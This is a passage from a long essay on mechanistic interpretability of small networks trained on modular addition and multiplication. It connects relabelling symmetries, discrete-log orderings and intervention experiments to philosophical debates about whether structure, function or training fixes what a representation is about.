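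Translations can also leave the table unchanged. If token a gets the left embedding row of a + s, token b gets the right embedding row of b + t, and token c gets the unembedding row of c + s + t, the network still adds, because (a + s) + (b + t) = (a + b) + (s + t). For example, with modulus 7, s = 1 and t = 2, the inputs 3 and 5 get the rows of 4 and 0. These sum to 4, and row 4 of the old unembedding now belongs to token 1, which is the sum of 3 and 5 modulo 7.

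In a circuit at frequency k, these translations add 2πks/p to each left input phase, 2πkt/p to each right input phase, and the sum of the two to each output phase. So an output phase that equalled the sum of the input phases before the translations still equals it afterwards.

Clavier proves that there are no other ways to preserve the table. For any finite commutative group, a relabelling of the inputs and output that keeps the composition table consists of one automorphism, applied in all three places, followed by translations of this kind. For modulus 113 there are 112 automorphisms and 113 choices for each of s and t, which gives

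$$113^2 \times 112 = 1{,}430{,}128$$

relabellings that keep every answer. Kotlar states the same formula for any finite group: the square of the number of elements times the number of automorphisms. For S₅ it gives 120² × 120 = 1,728,000.

The shuffles that preserve addition are a tiny share of all possible shuffles. With modulus 7, there are 5,040³, or about 128 billion, ways to shuffle the rows of the three tables, and only 49 × 6 = 294 of them do. The shuffles therefore produce 435,456,000 different token tables from a single hidden computation.

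Compared with most Latin squares, though, addition tables are extremely symmetric. Kotlar reports from work by McKay and Wanless that the share of Latin squares with any such symmetry other than the identity falls quickly towards zero as the squares get larger. An eight-symbol square that Kotlar analyses has one such symmetry, while the table for addition modulo 8 has 255. For a prime p, the number of symmetries can even identify the table up to isotopy. *Parity Types, Cycle Structures and Autotopisms of Latin Squares* (2012) cites a proof by Browning, Stones and Wanless that, among squares with p symbols, only those isotopic to addition modulo p have a number of symmetries, counting the identity, that is divisible by p².

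Sharing weights between the tables reduces the number of rearrangements. If both inputs use the same embedding, s must equal t. If the unembedding must also match the embedding, s must equal 2s, so s is 0 and only the automorphisms remain.

| Tables that must have the same arrangement | Rearrangements that preserve addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,430,128 |
| Left and right embeddings | 12,656 |
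| Both embeddings and the unembedding | 112 |

### Swapping and reversing embeddings

The embedding swap mentioned earlier was one of several interventions that Wu and colleagues tried on networks for addition modulo 53, repeating tests that Stander, Yu and colleagues had run on S₅. The figures are averages over 128 training runs:

| Change to the network | Mean accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|
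| None | 99.55% |
| Left and right embeddings swapped | 3.85% |
| Sign of the left embedding reversed | 0.00% |
| Sign of the right embedding reversed | 0.00% |
| Both signs reversed | 99.69% |

The swap does a surprising amount of damage, given that a + b and b + a are equal. Wu and colleagues explain that each embedding feeds into its own weight matrix, so after the swap each matrix receives rows learned for the other. If the matrices were swapped too, the network would treat (a, b) as it used to treat (b, a), and its accuracy on addition would not drop.

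The same reasoning helps interpret the S₅ result, where the swap lowered accuracy to 1%. Order matters in S₅, so some drop was expected. But 840 of the 14,400 pairs give the same product in either order, so a network that only reversed the order of its inputs would still get 5.8% right. The swapped networks did worse, which suggests that the swap damaged the computation and did not just reverse the order.

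Reversing one sign leaves accuracy below the 1.9% expected from guessing among 53 answers, because the correct answer then gets the lowest score instead of the highest. In a single neuron, reversing the left wave turns cos A into −cos A, which changes the sign of the product 2 cos A cos B and makes the circuit's scores proportional to −cos w(a + b − c). When both waves are reversed, the two sign changes cancel, so the double reversal is an experimental case of different embeddings with the same operation. It rotates each circle by a half-turn, which is not one of the relabellings counted above, because with an odd modulus no token sits directly opposite another.

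The fall to 3.85% does not show that the embeddings determine the operation, because accuracy on addition would be low both for a broken network and for one that performs another operation perfectly. For example, reflecting the right embedding would lower accuracy on addition to about 1.9%, since a − b equals a + b only when b is 0, but accuracy on subtraction would be 99.55%. The table gives accuracy only for addition.

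Wu and colleagues conclude that such interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for one. Here, the interventions show that a network's answers depend on how well its embeddings fit the rest of its weights. Someone who denies that the embeddings settle what the network represents would expect this too.

### Are the tokens themselves labelled?

One objection is that the lookup tables connect the circuits to tokens, which are not numbers. Token 5 is a one-hot vector with its 1 in a particular position. Researchers use the numeral to name that position, but the network does not store it.

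For every rearrangement of rows, there is therefore a matching way to rename the tokens while leaving the weights unchanged. For example, if we read each token of a modulus-7 network as three times its usual number, modulo 7, all the network's answers are still correct. Adding a table that converts tokens to printed numerals would not settle the operation, because the same question would arise about the numerals.

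The objection also applies to the distinction between addition and subtraction. In a network with separate tables, the left input 5, the right input 5 and the output 5 are positions in three different lists, and calling them all "5" is a convention. If someone renames each right input as its negative modulo 7, so that 5 becomes 2, the same adding network becomes a subtracting one, and its weights don't rule out this naming.

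Some networks contain such links. A shared embedding links the left inputs to the right ones, because a token uses the same row in either position. Feeding the network's answers back in as inputs, as language models do when they write text one token at a time, would link the outputs to the inputs. If all three were linked, any renaming would have to be the same for all of them. No such renaming can turn addition into subtraction, because addition is associative and has an identity, and renaming preserves both properties, which subtraction lacks. But the networks in these experiments normally give a single answer, which is not fed back in.

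A supporter of the view can reply that the operation was always an operation on tokens. Given the convention that matches tokens across the three lists, the token table is a complete and definite function. It remains definite even if someone asks what the tokens stand for, a question that also applies to the keys of a pocket calculator. The supporter can add that the 112 automorphisms do not put the operation in doubt, because the network adds under all 112 ways of reading the tokens as numbers. These readings differ only in which token is 1. On this view, each hidden state stands for the token that the unembedding gives as its answer.

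This view is consistent, but it makes the operation no more specific than a pattern among tokens. Two networks with the same token table would then represent the same operation, even if one designer had multiplication in mind and the other addition.

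## The view that structure leaves the target open

A network for addition modulo 7 gives correct answers whether its tokens stand for remainders, days of the week or turns of a seven-sided figure. On one view, nothing inside the network determines which of these it represents, because it shares only structure with each of them. The view rests on a theory that states represent things by sharing their structure, and on two arguments that structure alone is too easy to share.

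### Representing by sharing a pattern

On a railway map, the dots along a line are in the same order as the stations along the track. Someone can therefore count dots to find out how many stops a journey has, even though the dots don't look like stations. In *Structural Representation and Surrogative Reasoning*, Chris Swoyer (1991) made this kind of reasoning central to his account of structural representation. A person moves from the things of interest to their stand-ins, works something out using the stand-ins, and applies the result to the original things. A modular-arithmetic network has the same three stages in its embedding, hidden computation and unembedding.

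In *Notes Toward a Structuralist Theory of Mental Representation* (2004), Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie applied the idea to brain states. Roughly, a system of states structurally resembles a domain if its states can be matched one-to-one with objects in the domain, and its relations with relations in the domain, so that matched relations hold among matched items. The match may cover only some of the objects and relations. They also require the relations among the representing states to be physical, such as distances or causal connections, rather than merely stipulated by an observer.

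For the seven hidden states imagined earlier, the relevant relation is that inputs a and b together produce the state for c. If the states are matched with the numbers 0 to 6 in the right way, this relation holds exactly when a + b = c modulo 7.

Cummins went further and held that a structure represents whatever it is isomorphic to. He distinguished what a structure represents from its target, which is what it is being used to represent on a given occasion. A map of Paris still has the structure of Paris when a tourist uses it in Rome, and the tourist's error is the mismatch between what the map represents, Paris, and its target, Rome.

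### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know the physical world only through its effects on our senses, so we can learn about its structure but not its intrinsic nature. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (1928) that knowing only the world's structure means knowing almost nothing about it.

His argument applies directly to the seven hidden states. Suppose someone claims that these states represent seven towns because some operation on the towns has the same structure.

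1. Match the states with the towns one-to-one, in any way at all.
2. Define an operation on the towns by copying the table across. If the states for 2 and 4 produce the state for 6, let the second and fourth towns "combine" to give the sixth.
3. The towns now have an operation with exactly the structure of addition modulo 7.

Only the number of towns mattered in the example. If any set of pairs or triples counts as a relation, then "there is a relation with this structure" is true of every collection of the right size. Newman proved that someone who knows only the structure knows only how many things there are, unless one says which relations are meant. Russell accepted this in a letter to Newman and wrote that he had not really intended to claim that only structure is known.

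### Putnam's permutation argument

Newman constructed a new relation on a domain, whereas Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), kept the domain and its facts fixed and changed what the words refer to. His best-known example reinterprets "cat" and "mat" so that in the actual world "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, yet the sentence "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible world.

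The general recipe is simpler than the example:

1. Begin with the intended interpretation, which gives each name an object and each predicate a set of objects (or of pairs, triples and so on).
2. Choose any permutation of the objects.
3. Let each name refer to the object that the permutation puts in place of its old referent, and change the set for each predicate in the same way.
4. A simple sentence such as "Felix is a cat" is true under the new interpretation exactly when it was true under the old one. More complex sentences are built from simple ones, so they keep their truth values too.

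The truth values of all our sentences therefore don't determine what the words in them refer to. Putnam drew a larger conclusion about realism, but that conclusion also requires the premise that nothing else determines reference. When critics proposed that causal connections determine reference, he answered that the word "cause" could be reinterpreted along with the other words.

In Z₇, swapping the labels 1 and 2 made 25 of the 49 sums false. Putnam's recipe would make them true again by also changing the meaning of "+". The true sum 1 + 1 = 2 would become 2 +\* 2 = 1, which is true of the new operation +\*. This works for all 5,040 relabellings of the seven elements. If the relabelling is an automorphism, +\* is ordinary addition, so the sums stay true without changing the meaning of "+".

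### Why restricting the relations does not help

The standard defence against both arguments is to restrict which relations count. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others and that words refer to the natural ones when they can. On this view, the property of being a cat is a better candidate for reference than one defined in terms of cats, cherries and whether any cat is on a mat. Putnam could object that a theory of naturalness is just more theory to reinterpret. Lewis replied that an interpretation must satisfy the constraint itself, not just make the sentences describing it true.

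O'Brien and Opie's requirement similarly restricts the representing side. A trained network easily satisfies it, because the inputs physically cause the hidden state. If the relation on the target side must also be natural, that rules out the seven towns, the operation +\*, and 5,034 of the 5,040 relabellings.

No restriction on relations can remove the other six, which are the automorphisms. Multiplication by 3 matches the same causal process in the network with the same operation on numbers, and changes only which state stands for 1. If addition modulo 7 meets the standard for a natural relation under one assignment, it meets it under all six, however strict the standard is. One can resist Putnam's conclusion by denying that his reinterpretations are legitimate, but the reinterpretation here uses only addition.

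Allowing a looser match than isomorphism leaves the target even more open, because more domains fit. Swoyer, O'Brien and Opie all allow looser matches, as a theory of maps and brains must, since few maps show everything.

Some defenders therefore accept that structure fits many things and say that something else, such as training or use, selects the target. On Cummins's theory, for example, the target depends on the function of the system that uses the representation. One can also deny that isomorphic targets need to be told apart. Anyone who gives either answer accepts the main claim of this view, that structure alone does not select one target.

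### Multiplication as addition

An automorphism exchanges elements within one domain. An isomorphism between two domains creates a larger ambiguity, because it leaves open which operation the network performs. As in the earlier example with powers of 3 modulo 7, labelling numbers by their exponents turns multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 11 into addition modulo 10. The powers of 2 modulo 11, for exponents 0 to 9, are 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6. A number's exponent is called its discrete logarithm to base 2. For example, 3 × 4 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. The logarithms of 3 and 4 are 8 and 2, which sum to 0 modulo 10, the logarithm of 1.

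Three other bases also run through all ten nonzero remainders:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base 2** | 0 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| **Base 6** | 0 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Base 7** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| **Base 8** | 0 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Discrete logarithms turn the product 5 × 7 = 2 modulo 11 into a sum modulo 10: 4 + 7 = 1 in base 2, 6 + 3 = 9 in base 6, 2 + 1 = 3 in base 7 and 8 + 9 = 7 in base 8. Addition modulo 10 has four automorphisms, and any two matchings differ by one of them, so there are exactly four matchings. Only 1 and 10 keep the same partners in all four. The identity 1 always matches the identity 0, and 10 always matches 5 because each is the only other element in its domain that gives the identity when combined with itself.

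There are 48 ways to match multiplication modulo 113 with addition modulo 112, one for each number from 1 to 112 that shares no factor with 112 other than 1.

A third candidate is the rule that combines a and b into ab + a + b modulo 11, which equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. For example, it combines 2 and 3 into 0, and adding 1 to every label turns this into 3 × 4 = 1. With this relabeling, the rule on every number except 10 has the same table as multiplication without zero. Ten hidden states that fit any one of the three operations therefore fit the other two as well.

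Addition modulo 10, multiplication modulo 11 without zero, and composing rotations of a regular ten-sided figure are all ordinary operations with short definitions, so a preference for natural relations does not obviously favour one of them. Training data does not help either, because if the tokens are arbitrary, the same dataset fits all three.

### The network that seemed to need every frequency

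If this is right, a network trained on multiplication without zero should contain the same circuits as one trained on addition. Early evidence seemed to contradict this. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97 and broke their weights down into waves. The networks trained on addition used a few frequencies, as expected, but those trained on multiplication used all frequencies about equally, in both the embedding and the weights from neurons to scores, and relied more on cosines than on sines.

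They computed these waves with the tokens in numerical order. That is the right order for addition, but a multiplication circuit should place its tokens round the circle in the order of the powers of some base. Modulo 11, the simplest circuit of this kind gives +1 to even powers of 2 and −1 to odd ones. Along the list of powers it alternates regularly, which makes it a single wave. In numerical order, the numbers 1 to 10 receive

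$$+\ -\ +\ +\ +\ -\ -\ -\ +\ -$$

and the pattern looks irregular. Comparing it with a sine wave at each of the five frequencies gives

$$\left|\sum_{a=1}^{10} s(a)\,\sin\frac{2\pi k a}{11}\right| = \sqrt{11}\approx 3.32\qquad\text{for } k=1,2,3,4,5$$

where s(a) is the sign for a. The single wave has spread with perfect evenness over every frequency.

The same flat spectrum appears for any prime modulus and any circle in discrete-log order, because of another relabelling. In numerical order, multiplying every token by k turns a wave of frequency 1 into a wave of frequency k. In discrete-log order, it moves every token the same distance along the list of powers, which only rotates the circle. The circle therefore matches numerical waves of frequency 1 and frequency k equally well. (The sums involved are called Gauss sums.) A single multiplication circuit thus produces a flat spectrum when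 someone analyses it in numerical order.

The preference for cosines has a likely explanation too. For an odd prime p, the token −a lies halfway along the list of powers from a. A wave that completes an even number of cycles over the list has the same value at a and −a, so only cosines can match it in numerical order. If the number of cycles is odd, the two values are opposite and only sines can match. The networks that Furuta and colleagues trained would show a cosine bias if most of their weight in discrete-log order were on even frequencies. They could not use even frequencies alone, because every circuit would then give c and −c the same score.

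Furuta and colleagues report that the network for ab + a + b also used all frequencies, but with sine as well as cosine components. The same account explains this, because the circles for ab + a + b are those for multiplication with every label shifted by 1. The shift leaves the strength of each frequency unchanged but mixes its cosine with its sine.

### Putting the tokens in the order of the powers

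Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, tested the explanation directly. He trained a one-layer transformer of the kind that Nanda and colleagues used, on multiplication modulo 113 with zero left out. It saw 3,763 of the 12,544 pairs and reached 100% accuracy on the rest. Nguyen then analysed the same weights twice, once with the tokens in numerical order and once in order of their logarithms to base 3:

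| Measurement | Numerical order | Discrete-log order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies (0 = evenly spread, 1 = concentrated) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Three are even, which would give this network a cosine bias in numerical order. Only 47 shares no factor with 112, so only its circuit contains a full copy of the group. Without that circuit, the network could not distinguish an answer from its negative.

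In follow-up runs, Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven main frequencies each. At modulus 113, the pattern appeared with about 80% of random seeds, and the other networks remain unexplained. All the evidence measures fit, and Nguyen did not delete frequencies to see whether the network depends on them, a test that Nanda and colleagues ran for addition.

Other work supports the same conclusion. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, had already given explicit weights for multiplication, with discrete logarithms inside the cosines. They also trained networks with 500 squaring neurons on half of the multiplication table modulo 97, and the weights became periodic when reordered by logarithm. (Nguyen lists this work among the analyses in numerical order, but the paper itself describes the reordering.) *Emergence in non-neural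 models* (2024) applies the reordering to a non-neural model trained on multiplication modulo 61. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives the embedding's expected shape from a base whose powers cover the nonzero remainders.

In one deletion experiment, Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, trained modified transformers on multiplication modulo 113 and removed all but the five strongest frequencies from their scores. Accuracy stayed above 99.75%. This points to a discrete-log ordering, since five of the 56 frequencies would carry only about 9% of a flat spectrum.

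The finding that multiplication needs all frequencies therefore appears to come from the order in which the researchers listed the tokens. No step in the network computes a logarithm, although Nguyen describes the network as multiplying by taking logarithms and adding them. The embedding is a lookup table, and training gave each row the values the task required. A network trained on addition modulo 112 could have exactly the same rows under different token names, and one could equally say that it adds by taking powers and multiplying them.

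The sparse spectrum does not determine the base either. Switching to base 27, which is 3³, multiplies each of Nguyen's frequencies by 3 modulo 112, so 2, 8, 47 and 56 become 6, 24, 29 and 56, counting k and 112 − k as the same frequency. The spectrum is equally sparse in all 48 bases.

### New tables around an old computation

Furuta and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the hidden computation from the lookup tables. They trained a transformer on one operation until it generalised, froze everything except the embedding and unembedding, and trained new tables for another operation. With small training sets, a frozen part from addition sped up the learning of multiplication, and vice versa. This faster learning is better evidence than success alone that the two operations can use the same hidden computation, because a frozen random network might also learn the task with suitable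 tables.

This is to be expected from the circuit's algebra. The derivation of its score, cos(α + β − γ), holds for any angles α, β and γ, not only multiples of 2π/97. A new embedding can therefore space 96 tokens around a circle that used to hold 97. Albert's theorem limits what rearranging the existing embedding rows can achieve, but newly trained rows can take any values. For this sort of circuit, then, the hidden computation alone does not determine even the number of elements.

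Freezing the embedding instead had the opposite effect. Frozen embeddings from addition sped up learning of subtraction, and vice versa, but neither transferred to multiplication, and embeddings from multiplication didn't transfer to either of them. All three operations could be learned with a frozen random embedding, so freezing alone was not the obstacle. Random embeddings probably work because 97 random vectors in 128 dimensions are linearly independent, so later weights can extract any function of the token, including a wave in discrete-log order. A trained addition embedding has most of its content in a few circles, and waves in another order are hard to recover from those.

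Subtraction's embedding was as sparse as addition's, but the weights from neurons to scores were unequal for cosines and sines. Networks given a frozen part from a network trained on addition or multiplication could not learn subtraction. Furuta and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithms differ, and some difference is expected when both inputs share one embedding. But networks also failed to learn subtraction with a frozen part from a subtraction network, so failure to transfer is weak evidence that two algorithms differ.

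### Zero and other numbers without inverses

Zero has no discrete logarithm, because no power of 2 is a multiple of 11. Multiplying by zero also gives zero whatever the other input is, so the full multiplication table is not a group table. Any network trained on the full table has to treat zero separately.

The explicit weights of Doshi and colleagues do this with one extra neuron, which responds only to token 0 and raises only the score of answer 0. If one input is 0 and the other is 5, this neuron fires, while the other neurons receive one wave instead of two and their contributions average out. If neither input is 0, the extra neuron does not fire and the others combine rotations as usual.

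Including zero rules out some targets. Zero times any number is zero, and addition modulo 112 has no element that behaves this way, so it no longer matches the full multiplication table for modulus 113. It matches again if one adds an error value and stipulates that any sum involving that value is also an error. All 48 matchings still work, each now pairing zero with the error value.

With a composite modulus, more numbers lack inverses. Modulo 15, for example, 3 × 4 and 3 × 14 both give 12, so knowing the product and the factor 3 isn't enough to recover the other factor. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, studied such multiplication tables, mainly for modulus 165 = 3 × 5 × 11. They sort the numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. If no prime divides the modulus twice, each class is a group under multiplication. Modulo 15, the class {3,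 6, 9, 12} has 6 as its identity, since 6 × 3 = 3, 6 × 9 = 9 and likewise for the others. The inverse of 12 is 3, because their product is 6. Chen and colleagues propose that a network first computes which class the product falls into and then applies the character test within that class.

In Chen and colleagues' main transformer for modulus 165, reordering the tokens within each class showed that a few frequencies held most of the embedding's energy. For the 80 numbers that have inverses, eight of 79 frequencies held 97% of it. Characters of the classes explained from 71% of the variance in the scores for the 80 invertible numbers to 99% for a class of only two numbers, where a good fit is easy. One attention head also showed blocks that followed the classes. Chen and colleagues describe all this evidence as correlational, and they left the multiplication step in the neurons for later work.

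The extra classes narrow down the assignments. The group of 80 invertible numbers has 768 automorphisms by itself, but only eight extend to the whole table, because a relabelling that respects the classes must treat the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11 separately, and these have one, two and four relabellings respectively. A structure with fewer symmetries leaves fewer assignments open, but eight remain here. Any other domain with the same table also fits as well as multiplication does.

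## The view that training or use fixes the target

If a structure fits many targets equally well, its history or use may determine which one it represents. People train modular-arithmetic networks for a purpose and read their answers in a particular way. Several philosophical theories make content depend on such facts. These theories can handle many cases that structure alone leaves open, but automorphisms are harder for them.

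### What a state is for

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which the content of a state depends on its function, meaning the effect that explains why selection or learning kept it, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. Ruth Millikan developed one version in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A standard example is the honeybee dance. The angle of the dance varies with the direction of nectar, and other bees, which Millikan calls consumers, use the angle to choose where to fly. On her theory, the dance stands for the direction in which nectar must lie for the consumers to succeed in the way their ancestors did.

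The structure of the dances does not determine which direction each one stands for. Matching each dance to the direction 90° to the left of the nectar would preserve that structure, because turning every direction by the same amount leaves the angles between them unchanged. The same is true of a turn by any other angle. The function of the dances selects one of these matchings, because bees that followed a rotated one would miss the nectar.

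Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) extends the approach to learning and combines it with structure. Shea begins with a system's task functions, the outcomes it produces reliably across varied conditions because of natural selection, learning from feedback, a contribution to its own survival or deliberate design. A state's content comes from the relation to the world that explains how the system achieves those outcomes. The relation can be a correlation or a shared structure. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain fire at particular places, and the links between the cells match the layout of the places. This shared structure helps the rat plan a route, but each cell is also tied to its own place by correlation, so a rotated or mirrored version of the map would match cells to the wrong places.

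Trained networks seem to suit this theory well. Training is learning from feedback, and the outcome it reinforces is the correct answer token. The theory also accounts for error. If a network trained on modular addition gives one wrong answer, its token table is strictly that of some other operation. On Shea's theory, the network still has the function of adding and has failed to perform it once.

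### One gate, two functions

The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that content from outside a device can decide even which mathematical function it computes. The usual illustration is an electronic gate with two inputs, whose output is high whenever at least one input is high. In Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, the example comes from earlier work by Ned Block and Mark Sprevak. The gate's behaviour is the same in every column of this table, and only the labels differ:

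| Inputs | Output | High = 1, low = 0 | High = 0, low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

With the first labelling, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. With the second, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND.

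Shagrir then connects the gate to two pressure sensors and a robot arm. In one arrangement, high voltage stands for pressure, and the arm moves if either sensor detects pressure. In the other, low voltage stands for pressure, and the arm moves only if both sensors detect it. The operation that explains the movement is OR in the first arrangement and AND in the second. Because the gate is the same in both, Shagrir concludes that the difference comes from something outside it, and he proposes that it comes from what the voltages represent.

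He had made the general argument earlier with a different example. Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, describes a device with two gates that respond differently to three voltage ranges: below 2.5 volts, 2.5 to 5, and above 5. If the dividing line between 0 and 1 is at 5 volts, one gate computes AND and the other gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. Together they add two binary digits. If the line is at 2.5 volts, both gates compute OR. The argument from here has three steps:

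1. A physical system can carry out several formal structures at once.
2. When scientists say what the system computes, they count only the structure that underlies its task.
3. Something beyond the structures must therefore pick out that one, and Shagrir argues that it is the content of the system's states.

The two examples match the distinction Papayannopoulos and colleagues drew. Moving the dividing line changes which voltages count as the same state, whereas swapping 0 and 1 keeps the grouping and changes how the states are interpreted.

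Others accept that the problem exists but do not accept this solution. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) argue in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* that a system's dynamics do not determine which function it computes, except in special cases. The philosopher Curtis-Trudel holds that a system has no unique computational identity until someone fixes a labelling scheme. Other philosophers appeal to facts about the environment that need not be facts about content. Shagrir (2022) discusses this possibility in *The Nature of Physical Computation* as an objection to what he calls his "Master Argument".

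Exchanging 0 and 1 in the AND table produces a different table, so the exchange is not an automorphism of AND. The only other way to map the two labels onto themselves is to leave both unchanged, so AND's only automorphism is the identity. Once we know that the gate computes AND, we therefore know which voltage represents 1.

A gate that reverses its single input is closer to a modular-addition network. It turns high voltage into low and low into high, so it computes NOT whichever voltage is labelled 1. Similarly, multiplying a network's number labels by 3 modulo 7 preserves addition, although the state that stood for 1 now stands for 3. Shagrir's argument concerns which function a device computes, and these labellings all give the same function. If outside content still has a role, it is to determine which state stands for which number.

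*Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) compares the gate with the two square roots of −1, i and −i. Exchanging i and −i throughout the complex numbers preserves every sum and product, so it is an automorphism, unlike the gate's exchange. In the networks, if we write a circle's points as complex numbers, the same exchange turns the circle for frequency k into its mirror image at −k.

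The gate's real counterpart is the pair of operations matched in the previous section, multiplication modulo 11 without zero and addition modulo 10. Shagrir's outside content would have to determine which of these two functions the network computes, just as it does with AND and OR for the gate.

### What the feedback rewards

Training rules out most ways of reading the tokens, because a network's function can hardly be to produce false sums. If the network was trained on the full table for modulus 7, only the six readings that correspond to the group's automorphisms remain.

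Feedback cannot single out one of the six readings, because every training example is true under all of them. A wrong answer is also false under all six. If the network answers 2 for inputs 3 and 5, the usual reading gives 3 + 5 = 2, and the reading that multiplies every number by 3 gives 2 + 1 = 6, both of which are false modulo 7. Training therefore determines which answers are right but not which token stands for the number 1.

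Honeybees differ from the network because their dances guide flights in real directions, and a bee that misreads the direction misses the nectar. In the network, the unembedding consumes the hidden state, and a program consumes the answer by comparing it with a stored token. The answer passes that comparison under all six readings.

A partial training set also leaves open how far the function extends, because operations like Kripke's quus fit all the feedback as well as addition does. One reply is that the function was addition because a circuit that combines rotations explains the successes and also gives correct sums for the untrained pairs. Shea's emphasis on explanation supports this reply, but the reply depends on the network having such a circuit.

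Before grokking, the network may not yet have the circuit. He et al. trained a network for modulus 23 on 75% of the pairs, with both inputs sharing an embedding. At the end of the memorisation phase, it correctly answered all training pairs and the test pairs whose reversed version was in the training set, but failed on all the others. A single frequency had begun to stand out in each neuron, but the rest of the spectrum was still noisy. Weight decay later removed most of the noise, and the network generalised. It is hard to decide from feedback alone whether its earlier failures were errors in addition or whether training had given it no function to get right on those pairs.

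### Relabelling a whole training run

Even if every example is true under six readings, training could still produce one arrangement more often than the others. For instance, it might tend to put tokens 0 and 1 next to each other on the circle, and someone could then argue that training had made 1 the basic step. Under the usual conditions, the symmetry mentioned earlier rules out such a tendency, because it makes all frequencies equally common at a prime modulus.

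Take a network with one row of weights per token in each table, a prime modulus p, and training on the full addition table. Let θ be all its weights, and let u be a whole number that is not a multiple of p. Write Rθ for the same weights after every table gives token a the row that belonged to token ua. All weights that do not belong to a particular token stay where they are. The score that the relabelled network gives to answer c is then

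$$f_{R\theta}(c\mid a,b)=f_\theta(uc\mid ua,ub)$$

For the pair (a, b), the correct answer is a + b. The relabelled network gives it the score that the old network gave to u(a + b) = ua + ub, which was the correct answer for (ua, ub). The loss for one pair in the new network is therefore the loss for another pair in the old one. As (a, b) runs through the whole table, so does (ua, ub). Adding up the same losses in a different order gives

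$$L(R\theta)=L(\theta)$$

Because R only moves weights to new places, the gradient of the loss (the list of its slopes with respect to each weight) moves with them. One step of training with step size η then satisfies

$$R\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(R\theta)=R\big(\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)\big)$$

Relabeling before training gives the same result as relabeling afterwards. This holds for the whole run because the argument applies to each step in turn.

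The starting weights are random. If each token's weights come independently from the same distribution, θ and Rθ are equally likely starting points, so they lead to equally likely results. A wave of frequency k in the first result is a wave of frequency uk in the second, because token a now has the value that belonged to ua. If K is the set of frequencies in a trained network and uK is the set obtained by multiplying each of them by u, then

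$$\Pr(K)=\Pr(uK)$$

For modulus 7, multiplying the frequencies {1, 2} by 3 gives {3, 1}, counting k and −k as the same frequency, and multiplying by 3 again gives {2, 3}. A network that ends up with two frequencies is equally likely to have any of these pairs. For modulus 113, the set of frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found belongs to a family of 56 equally likely sets.

The argument needs several assumptions:

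- The input encoding must not make some tokens more alike than others. One-hot vectors meet this condition, but encodings that show the order of the numbers do not.
- The starting weights must be random in the way described, with no arrangement already built in.
- The loss and the training rule must treat all tokens alike. Weight decay does, since it shrinks every weight in the same proportion. So do momentum and Adam, two common refinements of gradient descent, if they apply the same formula and settings to every weight.
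- The training set must be the full table or a random part of it. One particular random part can favour some frequencies, but the part obtained by multiplying all its tokens by u is equally likely and favours the corresponding ones.

The argument needs a prime modulus only to cover every nonzero multiplier u. With a composite modulus, it still works for multipliers that have an inverse, so it connects frequencies that have the same greatest common divisor with the modulus.

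The equality applies within a family of sets and does not compare different families. For modulus 113, for example, no multiplier takes {1, 2} to {1, 3}, so training could favour one of these pairs. An experiment by He and colleagues shows that the choice can matter. They built predictors from 128 neurons, restricted them to some of the frequencies, and averaged the loss over all possible sets of each size. With the 11 frequencies of modulus 23, multiplication sorts the sets as follows:

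| Frequencies used | Possible sets | Families | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 55 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 330 | 30 | 0.029 | 0.016 |

All single frequencies belong to one family, and their losses hardly vary. With the same phases, the losses should be identical, so the small spread probably comes from the choice of phases. With two or four frequencies, there are several families, and the spread is much larger relative to the mean.

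Each trained network ties every token to particular points on particular circles, even if training was equally likely to produce any other arrangement in the same family. Similarly, a fair coin has a definite result once it lands. The symmetry shows that training reached a particular arrangement in the family by chance. No fact about the number 1 made training put token 1 where it did.

### How a neuron settles on a frequency

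Researchers have worked out how the random starting weights determine a neuron's frequency. He and colleagues describe the process as a lottery. At the start, a neuron's weights contain a little of every frequency. For each one, let α be the size of the wave in the input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. The circuit needs D to be zero. For squaring neurons with small starting weights, trained on the full table, the three quantities change approximately at the rates

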